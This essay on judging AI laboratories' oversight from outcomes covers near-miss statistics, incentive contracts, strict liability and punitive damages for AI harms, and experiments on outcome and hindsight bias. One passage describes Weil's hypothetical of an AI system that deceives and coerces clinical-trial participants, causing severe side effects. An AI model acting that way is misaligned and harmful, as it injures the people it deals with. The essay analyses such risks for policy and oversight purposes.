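Near misses are more useful evidence than serious harms because they are more common. With the figures in the table, one year without a near miss is about as strong evidence as eight years without serious harm. But the laboratory has to notice and report its near misses. If sound laboratories reported every year in which they had one, and weak laboratories reported only a third of such years, both would report near misses in 20% of years and their records would look the same. This is one argument for mandatory reporting backed by inspection.

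Outcomes can also influence an evaluation without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) describes an insurance system that decides which claims need specialist attention. If the insurer labels past decisions according to how the claims turned out, a poor decision counts as correct whenever the claim happens to settle quietly. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it tested an automated monitor against past cases and labelled a case "safe" just because no harm followed.

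### How much a clean record can rule out

A laboratory that has not had an accident can use the rule of three to estimate how high its accident rate could be. After n independent trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an accident in each trial is about 3/n.

If the chance of an event in one trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

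A thousand clean runs of an AI agent are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. If the laboratory then starts 100,000 runs a week, 300 of them could fail. Ten quiet years are compatible with an annual rate of about 30% by the rule of three, or 26% by the exact formula, so they cannot rule out even the 10% rate of weak oversight. Lowering the bound to 2% would take almost 150 quiet years.

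The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of an event and that no trial affects another. A new model, tool or set of instructions can change p, which would violate the first assumption. The laboratory must then start counting again unless it has other grounds for thinking the new arrangement is no riskier.

Even runs of the same model are hardly independent, because every copy has the same flaws. If a certain kind of request triggers a flaw, thousands of runs may go well before anyone makes that request, and then many may fail together once people do. A thousand nearly identical runs may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The bound also rises if the monitors miss failures, doubling to about 6/n if they detect only half.

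### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Penalties can influence how carefully people work in future, regardless of what they reveal about the past. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (such as a laboratory's board) cannot observe the effort of an agent it relies on (such as its head of oversight). The board can tie the agent's pay to results, but results also depend on luck, so an agent who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept it.

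Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should vary with results. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a simpler version with only two levels of effort, high and low:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × (1 − L(x)/H(x))

Here s(x) is the agent's pay after result x, and u′ is the value to the agent of a little more pay, and it falls as pay rises. L(x) and H(x) are the chances of result x under low and high effort. The constant λ reflects what it takes to get the agent to accept the job, and μ reflects what it takes to make high effort worthwhile. Both constants are positive, so pay should be higher after results that are more typical of high effort.

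In the Bayesian example, L/H after a serious harm is 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5, so the expression in brackets is −4. After a quiet year, the expression is about +0.08. The best contract therefore gives the overseer a small bonus in most years and a much larger penalty after a harm. These L/H ratios are the inverse of the ratios the regulator used to revise the odds.

Yet in the model, the board already knows that the agent worked hard, because it offered a contract that makes high effort the agent's best choice. It therefore draws no conclusion from the accident. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract still looks as if it were based on statistical inference. The board has to impose the penalty anyway, because an agent who expected it to relent would have no reason to make the effort. The penalty is one of the terms of the job and doesn't imply that the agent was careless.

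Under Holmström's informativeness principle, the board should base pay on another fact if it reveals something about the agent's conduct beyond what the existing measures show, and should otherwise ignore it. In his example of insurance against break-ins, the householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows. The size of the loss therefore adds no information about the precautions. The householder should pay a fixed amount after any break-in, as an incentive to take precautions, and the insurer should cover the rest.

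If a release manager's care affects whether an AI agent leaks data but not how much it leaks, a small leak should reduce the manager's bonus by as much as a large one. Under Nagel's formula for blame, which multiplies fault by seriousness, the manager would receive much more blame for the large leak. If care also limits the size of leaks, for example because a careful manager restricts the agent's access, then size is evidence of the manager's care and should affect the bonus.

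The principle also gives a reason to look at outcomes at other laboratories. If an unknown flaw in shared software causes leaks at five laboratories in one week, each leak is weaker evidence about that laboratory's own manager. But Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. Laboratories that warn one another about security flaws might stop if each gained from the others' accidents.

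If the board can observe the agent's action directly, it can base penalties on the action and ignore the result. Holmström's 1979 paper shows that even imperfect information about the action can improve the contract. Logs that record whether a reviewer opened each file are therefore worth using, although they don't show how carefully the reviewer read. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* credits the principle with a substantial impact on research into pay, insurance and regulation, but the original proof depends on technical assumptions.

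A more practical difficulty is that most jobs involve several tasks. A reviewer's speed is easy to measure but their care is not, so a large bonus for speed will draw effort away from care. Holmström's solution is to weaken the incentive for the easily measured task. It is best to offer no bonus for speed if care is essential but can't be measured at all, and the two tasks compete directly for the reviewer's time. He thinks pressure for measurable results in exploration probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because safety was harder to monitor.

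### Negligence and strict liability

Courts and legislators have a similar problem when an AI system harms people outside the laboratory. They can make the laboratory pay only if it was negligent, or make it pay regardless. The legal economist Steven Shavell has made much of the case for the second option. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he considers a blasting company that could spend $1,000 on a safety barrier and reduce the expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do) by $5,000. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will build the barrier without a court telling it to.

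To apply strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred, if no one disputes who caused it. To apply negligence, it must also know which precautions were possible, what they would have cost, how much they would have helped and which ones the company took. Under negligence, companies therefore have little incentive to take precautions that courts cannot assess. Shavell's example is a construction firm that keeps using an old crane because it would be hard to prove that the firm clearly needed a newer one. In an AI laboratory, such precautions might include reading alerts attentively or developing a better monitor than any laboratory has yet built.

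A negligence rule also gives careful people no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) describes drivers who take due care and so never pay for the accidents that still happen. They will drive on a whim, even if the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure of the trip. Suppose a data leak would cost users $50 million and a carefully tested release has a 2% chance of causing one, so the expected harm is $1 million. If the release is worth only $600,000 to the laboratory and its customers, it should not go ahead, but a laboratory liable only for negligence would still profit from it.

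Strict liability has a corresponding weakness, which is that people who expect compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. They might, for example, entrust more private data to AI agents. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. The choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. With frontier models, that is more likely to be the developer's, since many of the people at risk may never have used the system.

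American courts generally impose strict liability only if an activity is uncommon and is highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell found no other country that requires the activity to be uncommon. He traces this requirement to the advisers who worked on an influential summary of American tort law in 1938, and thinks courts should drop it. The requirement would be especially awkward for AI, because a developer's legal position would improve as more people used its dangerous system.

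### Paying without a verdict

Strict liability lets a court order payment without criticising anyone's conduct. In the English case Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), water from Rylands's reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Fletcher's coal mines. The House of Lords held Rylands responsible even though he was not at fault. In a French case of 1930, a department store's delivery truck hit a girl, and the court imposed liability although nobody could show that the driver had been negligent. New Zealand went further in 1974 and replaced the right to sue for personal injury with a general no-fault compensation scheme.

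If the careful laboratory compensates its users after a leak, the payment adds no evidence beyond the leak. A regulator who has already lowered their estimate that the laboratory's oversight was sound because of the leak should not lower it again because the laboratory paid. A court judgment for negligence does add evidence, because it includes a finding of fault.

### Harms too large to pay for

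Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent harm that it could not pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the damage they might do. A company with $20 billion in assets and insurance loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $2 trillion one, so liability gives it no reason to keep the smaller accident from becoming the larger one.

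*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. Under Weil's proposal, courts would also award punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a catastrophe. By February 2026, when Weil was due to present the framework at Harvard College (2026), it also required developers to carry more insurance as their models gained more dangerous capabilities.

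Weil's argument against relying on negligence resembles Shavell's. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that if someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so the best current practice may not be good enough. Developers are better placed than regulators to find out what would be good enough, and Weil thinks they will try harder if they have to pay when they fail. He expects liability to slow them down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits.

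Weil's main example is an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, some of whom suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate the injured. Weil would add a charge for the chance that a system that behaves this way would have done something far worse.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil supposes that a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which equals 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the developer would owe $1 billion. Courts would divide that sum among the smaller accidents for which people could actually sue. They would charge the most for accidents where the steps needed to prevent them would also have most reduced the risk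 of catastrophe.

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, partly to express disapproval. Weil would remove that requirement. The damages would then be a price for the risk, and a developer could owe them without having been reckless or even negligent. He thinks courts are unlikely to make this change on their own. State legislatures could make it, although the US Constitution may limit the size of the awards. The name would also be a problem, since few people would see "punitive" damages as neutral.

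The proposal depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. He told AXRP that existing insurance policies tend to cover losses up to around $10 billion. If that is the limit and a life is again valued at $10 million, the damages could cover a million deaths in the first case but only 10,000 in the second. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models before release if warnings turn out to be rare.

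Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and replies that the formula for damages must put heavy weight on the connection between the two. That is sensible, but the connection may be very hard to estimate for a new kind of system.

### Courts that see too little

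Weil's punitive damages give up one of the main advantages of strict liability. A court that awards only compensation needs to know how much harm occurred, but to set these damages it would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil expects each side to call experts and thinks rough estimates will be good enough, provided juries do not err consistently in one direction. But hindsight bias is a consistent error, and the jury would make its estimate after hearing what the system had done. Weil acknowledges that a failure can show what a developer should have known, but warns against reading too much into it.

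The economist Robin Hanson would limit juries' discretion with a fixed formula in which damages rise with the number of danger signs on a checklist. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement.

Requiring developers to insure against the worst harm their models might do could move part of the assessment ahead of any accident, because an insurer would have to examine the safeguards before knowing the outcome. It would also help with developers who don't expect to pay for a catastrophe because they dismiss the risk.

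Liability of either kind fails when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular developer. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over AI interference in an election, for example. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, published the same year, he finds that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may avoid being sued or be unable to pay.

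AI policy writers disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should have the central role. Shavell's analysis favours inspecting oversight in advance where the potential harms are largest, because a company could not pay for them afterwards.

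Other legal scholars oppose strict liability for all AI. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues that an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks, and that negligence and product liability law have long adapted to new technologies. He would address potential catastrophes through specific legislation. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different approaches for different kinds of AI harm.

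Strict liability, which makes businesses pay regardless of fault, could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it would duplicate insurance coverage and that the extra cost to potential victims could exceed the value of the added safety. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that whether to impose it depends on who can reduce the risk and who can insure what remains. He would not make the provider of an AI financial adviser pay whenever investments fall, because the adviser cannot control the market. The same test supports strict liability for a leak that better safeguards could have prevented, even if no court could have identified those safeguards.

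### Discouraged disclosure

A company that pays only when someone traces the harm to it has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a leak does $10 million of damage and the victims have a 50% chance of tracing it to the company. Under strict liability, the company pays $10 million if it discloses the leak and $5 million on average if it doesn't.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell have argued, as AXRP recounts, that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability. Here that would mean doubling the damages to $20 million, which restores the company's incentive to prevent leaks. But if companies that come forward also pay double, disclosure costs $20 million and silence costs $10 million on average, so the gain from keeping quiet rises from $5 million to $10 million.

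The solution is to double the damages only for companies that stay silent. Companies then pay $10 million on average whether they disclose or stay silent, and any extra penalty for concealment makes disclosure cheaper. Weil's punitive damages would need a similar discount for developers that come forward. Without one, developers would pay the most for admitting the accidents that came closest to catastrophe, which are the ones other laboratories can learn the most from.

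## Experiments in which only the outcome differs

When a laboratory discloses an accident, everyone who will judge its oversight learns that things went badly. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgement. Their basic method is to describe one decision with two different endings and compare how people rate it. Any difference in the ratings must come from the ending, since nothing else changes. A difference doesn't prove that the raters made a mistake, because the ending can be a clue to facts missing from the description. The most informative experiments therefore describe the decision as completely as possible.

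### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds and said that the decision maker had no other relevant information. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

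Participants rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. The difference was in the same direction in all five experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | What they rated | Advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
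| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | Quality of thinking, −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery and a cancer test | Quality of thinking, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | Quality of thinking, −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Surgery and a cancer test | Quality of thinking, −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, 0 to 100 | 2.9 for thinking, 3.4 for competence |
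| 5 | 111 | Bets on decks of cards | Willingness to let the same person decide again | After wins, 18 people became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

On the numerical scales, the gaps were between 3% and 17% of the full range. They might have been larger if each participant had seen only one version of a case. In the first four experiments, everyone rated both versions, spaced apart in a longer list, and many people in the first experiment said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, participants in that experiment rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in only 9%. The outcome had no effect in one pair, in which a physician ordered a worthless test for a foot infection. The average rating was 1.15 if the patient was cured and 1.20 if not.

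The third experiment used gambles because participants judging a physician might imagine that he knew some medical fact they did not. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. When he gambled, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Participants also marked the man down for prizes he had passed up. When he took the safe $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Overseers can face the same reaction whenever they hold something back. A manager who delays a release for more testing may look timid if a rival releases a similar agent without trouble, even though the odds had not changed.

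In everyday speech, a "bad decision" can mean one that ended badly, so participants might have rated the outcome because they thought the question asked them to. The fourth experiment therefore asked participants to predict the physician's future competence, as if prospective patients would use the ratings to choose a doctor. The instructions said that other hospital staff carried out the operation, so a death could not reflect on the physician's skill as a surgeon. Ratings of competence still depended slightly on the outcome.

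The fifth experiment gives the clearest evidence of error, because the outcome bias worked against the better decision. Each participant imagined that another student was betting for both of them on the colour of a card, and that they would each win $20 if it was red. There was an ordinary deck, with 26 red cards and 26 black, and a mystery deck with an unknown proportion of red to black. In one pair of conditions, the student bet on the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one.

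Switching was sensible only after a loss. If every mix of colours was equally likely initially, drawing one red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that the next will be red to about two thirds, so a student who has just won should stay with that deck. Drawing one black card lowers the chance to about a third, which makes the ordinary deck the better bet. So the losing student had made the better second choice. Yet of the 29 participants whose student won, 13 became more willing to let that student decide again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose student lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

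These participants were taking Baron's class on thinking and decision making. Their written explanations hardly ever cited the outcome. Many said that everything was luck, and many of those judging a student who had lost criticised the choice of a deck about which so little was known, although the winners had known just as little.

### What people say about whether outcomes should count

At the end of the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

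Some participants in the fourth experiment defended judging decisions by their outcomes. A few treated good luck as a lasting trait of certain doctors, close to clairvoyance. Others thought the result matters most when a life is at stake. Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes were relevant, so the small effects in that experiment come entirely from people who rejected judging decisions this way.

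One explanation is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death on the operating table makes the 8% risk stand out, even when a judge tries to imagine not knowing about the death. In the second experiment, participants rated how much each argument for and against the decision mattered. They gave more weight to the arguments in favour after good outcomes, but only when a physician had chosen surgery. The pattern did not appear when the patient chose, or in the testing cases. The outcome still affected ratings of the decision in those cases, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

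### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Thirty-five years later, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They also switched to a between-participants design, in which each person sees only one version. This is closer to a real review, where an investigator reads about the release that leaked without seeing an identical one that did not.

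| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size in the replication | Effect size in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the old and new figures directly, because the calculation differs between the two designs. They also suggest that their own effect may be too large. Participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision, and they may have inferred from this that the outcome was supposed to matter. The replication used only one medical story.

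When asked whether the outcome should count, these participants answered very differently from the students. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they also showed outcome bias, rating the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. The effect size was 0.64, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Some of the other participants may have understood "the outcome" to mean the possible results that the physician had to weigh, which certainly should count. But if most of them meant what they appeared to say, many people accept outcome bias as a principle, and telling them to live up to their own standards would achieve little.

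The replication also tested three possible explanations. Participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51), so the lower ratings after a failure cannot come from a stronger sense of responsibility for failures. Neither responsibility nor the perceived importance of outcomes accounted for the effect. People who read about a success were more inclined to think that most others would also have chosen the operation, and this third explanation accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias in an exploratory analysis.

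In their written reasons, some participants objected on ethical grounds, mostly because the physician had made a decision that belonged to the patient. That was equally true whether the man lived or died, but 29 people gave ethical reasons when he died and only 16 when he lived. The death made people more likely to mention the fault. Similarly, investigators who open a laboratory's files only after an accident may find real weaknesses that are just as common in the files nobody opened.

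### Hindsight in a negligence case

Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities to study outcome bias apart from hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff had demonstrated in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his method, he gave people an account of a situation and asked how likely various endings were. He told some of them which ending had occurred and asked them to estimate what people who didn't know it would say. Their estimates for that ending were higher than the ones uninformed people actually gave. Knowing the ending also changed which details they considered relevant. Later researchers found hindsight bias among surgeons appraising cases and physicians assessing diagnoses, so professional training does not remove it.

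The legal consequences can be serious, because a court deciding whether someone was negligent has to estimate how likely an accident looked before it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or loose boats jammed under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator to raise the bridge would prevent this at a cost of $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage.

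The participants had to apply a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the injury P multiplied by the loss L. Here the precaution was worth taking if

$100,000 < P × $1,000,000

and so if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%. Everything depended on that one estimate.

One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter and flooded a bakery. The same actors played corresponding roles, and the six witnesses gave practically the same testimony. For example, a meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as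 the new bridge.

Of the 25 people at the hearing, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 jurors (58%) held the city liable for not having done so. In a second version of the trial, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, but 14 of 25 (56%) still held the city liable. Most jurors would therefore have held the city liable for doing what three quarters of the first group recommended. An AI laboratory could face the same problem if it left out an expensive safeguard after carefully estimating the risk, and a jury re-estimated that risk after a leak.

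Some features of the experiment make the size of the gap uncertain. A trial, unlike a hearing, invites people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case, and their jurors decided without deliberating together. The probability estimates clustered on either side of 10%. People who held the city liable put the risk at 17.8% on average, only slightly above the 15.9% given by those at the hearing who wanted the operator. Some jurors may have first decided that the city should pay and then chosen a higher number to fit that verdict.

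Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the people at the hearing may have been the ones who erred, by underestimating the risk of a disaster that had never happened. The experiment shows that the two groups disagree about the same evidence, but not which group was closer to the true risk.

### Ethical judgements and side-by-side comparison

Outcomes also affect ethical judgements. Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), in *No harm, no foul*, report six studies in which people judged questionable behaviour less ethical and punished it more harshly when it happened to end badly, even if chance settled the result. They did so even when they had found the behaviour acceptable before learning the consequences. The same effect could lead a laboratory's managers to call a shortcut misconduct after the first accident, even though they had tolerated it for months.

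The evidence here is less secure than for the surgical cases. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025) repeated a related experiment, which had found that chance results affect ethical ratings, especially when people can identify the victim. The main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the finding. *Fake data*, the section on suspected fabrication in the research-integrity blog Data Colada, also reports that the blog published evidence of fraud in four articles co-authored by Francesca Gino, one of the original researchers, that all four were retracted, and that a Harvard investigation found direct evidence of data tampering. The outcome-bias paper was not one of the four, but its results would be more credible if they came from other people's data.

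Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) also studied moral judgement and found that the effect of outcomes shrinks when people compare the lucky and unlucky cases side by side. Many people evidently don't believe, on reflection, that luck should make much difference. This finding also fits Baron and Hershey's first experiment, in which participants gave both versions of a case the same rating almost half the time. But an accident investigator has only the unlucky case, and the effect is largest when people judge a single case on its own.

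### Varying the decision as well as the outcome

The experiments described so far keep the decision the same and change only the result. They show that outcomes matter to people, but not whether outcomes matter more than the quality of the decision. To find out, a researcher has to vary both, which produces four combinations, because sound and unsound oversight can each be followed by harm or no harm.

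Mowen's *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* varied only the outcome of a dam manager's decision. The case was based on a 1986 flood in Oklahoma. The US Army Corps of Engineers held back water at Keystone Dam, hoping the rain would stop. It continued, and the Corps had to release far more water than if it had started earlier, flooding towns downstream.

The first study used 85 students on evening MBA courses. If the manager released water early, 400 homes would certainly flood. If he held it, all 600 homes would flood if the rain continued, and none would if it stopped. The expected loss from holding the water was therefore 600 homes times the chance that the rain continued. At a 1 in 3 chance, the expected loss was 200 homes, so holding was the better choice. At 2 in 3 it was 400, the same as from releasing the water, and at 4 in 5 it was 480, so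 holding was the worse choice. The manager always held the water. The students saw the same forecast he had, then learned whether the rain had continued.

The outcome affected all six ratings that Mowen collected. The forecast had no significant overall effect on ratings of the manager's decision, his competence or his skill as a decision-maker. Participants had understood the forecast, because it affected what they said they would do in his place, but they didn't use it much when judging him. They rated the decision highest when the odds were against the manager and the rain stopped anyway. Mowen calls this a hero effect, although the pattern was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

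A second study, of 109 adults recruited mostly through churches and clubs, made the choice simpler. Early release would flood 300 homes, and the chance of further rain was either 1 in 3 or 2 in 3. Participants rated the manager lower for the bad gamble than for the good one only when the rain continued and caused a flood. When the rain stopped, they rated the two gambles about equally. On every measure, the outcome explained more of the variation in ratings than the quality of the decision did.

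This suggests that careless approvals are unlikely to attract criticism until they cause damage. An engineer who approves two hundred changes without opening them, and has no mishap, is in the same position as the manager who gambled against the odds and won. Admiration for such people may be more dangerous to a laboratory than unfair blame, because colleagues will copy the people they admire.

Mowen's figures may exaggerate the problem because he asked participants to imagine that they lived below the dam. In the second study, those who read about the flood also learned that it had cost them about $25,000, and people who have just suffered such a loss are not neutral judges. The result probably applies better to users whose data an AI agent has leaked than to an auditor with nothing at stake.

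### Professionals as judges

Outcomes can affect professionals' judgments too, though experience of the work might help them to discount luck. The largest effect among professionals comes from Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthetists who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

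When specialists rated work in their own field, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The cases came from a collection of closed insurance claims that American anaesthetists were using to find the causes of accidents, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report by the patient-safety foundation APSF. Independent reviewers for that project judged whether substandard care had contributed to each injury. If they judged care more harshly when the injury was permanent, the project would have overestimated how often poor care led to the worst results and might have recommended the wrong precautions. Anyone who compiles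 a database of AI incidents with a column for "inadequate oversight" faces the same risk.

All the patients in these cases suffered some harm, so the experiment doesn't show how anaesthetists would rate the same care if nothing had gone wrong. That comparison matters more for AI oversight, because most careless approvals do no damage.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people judging a manager after a near miss tend to treat the near miss as a success, even when only luck prevented a disaster. A regulator who makes this mistake becomes slightly more confident in a laboratory's oversight after a near miss that should make them much less confident.

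Evaluators can also penalize people for being careful when nothing turns out to be wrong. Joseph Brazel and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors marked down financial auditors whose suspicion was justified but whose extra checks took time and found no error in the accounts. AI monitoring creates many such cases, because some alerts that justify a pause will turn out to be harmless. If managers treat each false alarm as an embarrassment, reviewers will learn to find reasons to dismiss the next alert.

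Outcomes also affect judgements of police searches. In an experiment that Kamin and Rachlinski recount, students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search. The legality of a search doesn't depend on what it finds, but participants had more sympathy for the person searched when the police found nothing than when they found damning evidence.

Academic reviewers also judge studies partly by their results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* describes a 2010 trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent peer reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript with the same methods. In one version the treatment worked, and in the other it made no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. A laboratory's safety staff could make the same mistake when they assess a test of a new monitor, by trusting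 a weak test because its result is good.

The same paper cites research by Liaw and colleagues suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among more senior doctors, although other work suggests that it grows stronger when doctors are thinking about their professional identity. Caplan's anaesthetists were already in practice and still showed the bias, so any protection from experience is far from complete.

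### Error or reasonable inference

The experiments show that people use outcomes when they judge decisions. Researchers disagree about how often this is a mistake. The answer depends largely on whether the outcome could tell participants anything relevant that they didn't already know.

The summaries of the anaesthetic cases left out much of what happened in the operating theatre. A reviewer who thought a permanent injury might mean the anaesthetist was slow to notice a problem wouldn't necessarily be irrational. However, Caplan and his colleagues had asked whether the care was reasonable and prudent, and reviewers who thought they had too little information could answer "impossible to judge". The reviewers were probably both inferring missing facts and reacting to the injury, and the design cannot separate the two.

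The drawbridge case is harder to classify. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the annual risk of a flood is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 15%. The juror's overall estimate is 9%, which is below the threshold for hiring the operator. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so by Bayes' rule the juror should now think there is a two-thirds chance that the higher figure is right. The estimate then rises to about 11.7%, which is above the threshold, though the juror has made no error in reasoning.

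The judge had told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision. The flood had not happened yet, so under that instruction the juror should go back to 9%. But the flood might also affect which witnesses the juror believes. A retired dock inspector testified that boats had broken loose four or five times in his 40 years on the job, though he couldn't recall the occasions. The current inspector had seen none in ten years. After a runaway barge has caused a flood, the retired inspector's account looks more credible, and if it was true, the city could have learned of the danger by asking him. The outcome is then relevant to what the city could reasonably have found out, which is a proper question for the court.

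According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, judges often have to decide whether an outcome shows anything about the quality of the decision before it, but they do so inconsistently and have never treated outcomes systematically as a kind of evidence.

The inference defence fails for the roulette wheel because participants knew the odds, the man who gambled knew nothing more, and the result of the spin was no evidence about his reasoning. It fails even more clearly for the card decks, where the losing student had made the better choice. These experiments show that people still judge by results when the results carry no information. Baron and Hershey concede that some participants may not have believed the instructions about what the decision-maker knew, but they count this as a bias too unless the participants had good reason to disbelieve them.

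People who judge AI oversight often have a good reason to consider the outcome, since the odds they see usually come from the laboratory itself. A leak would rightly make an auditor more suspicious of those odds. We therefore can't use the experiments to work out what share of an auditor's reaction to a real accident would be mistaken. But the results suggest that the reaction would be stronger than the evidence justified, because people in the experiments reacted to the outcome even when it gave them no evidence.

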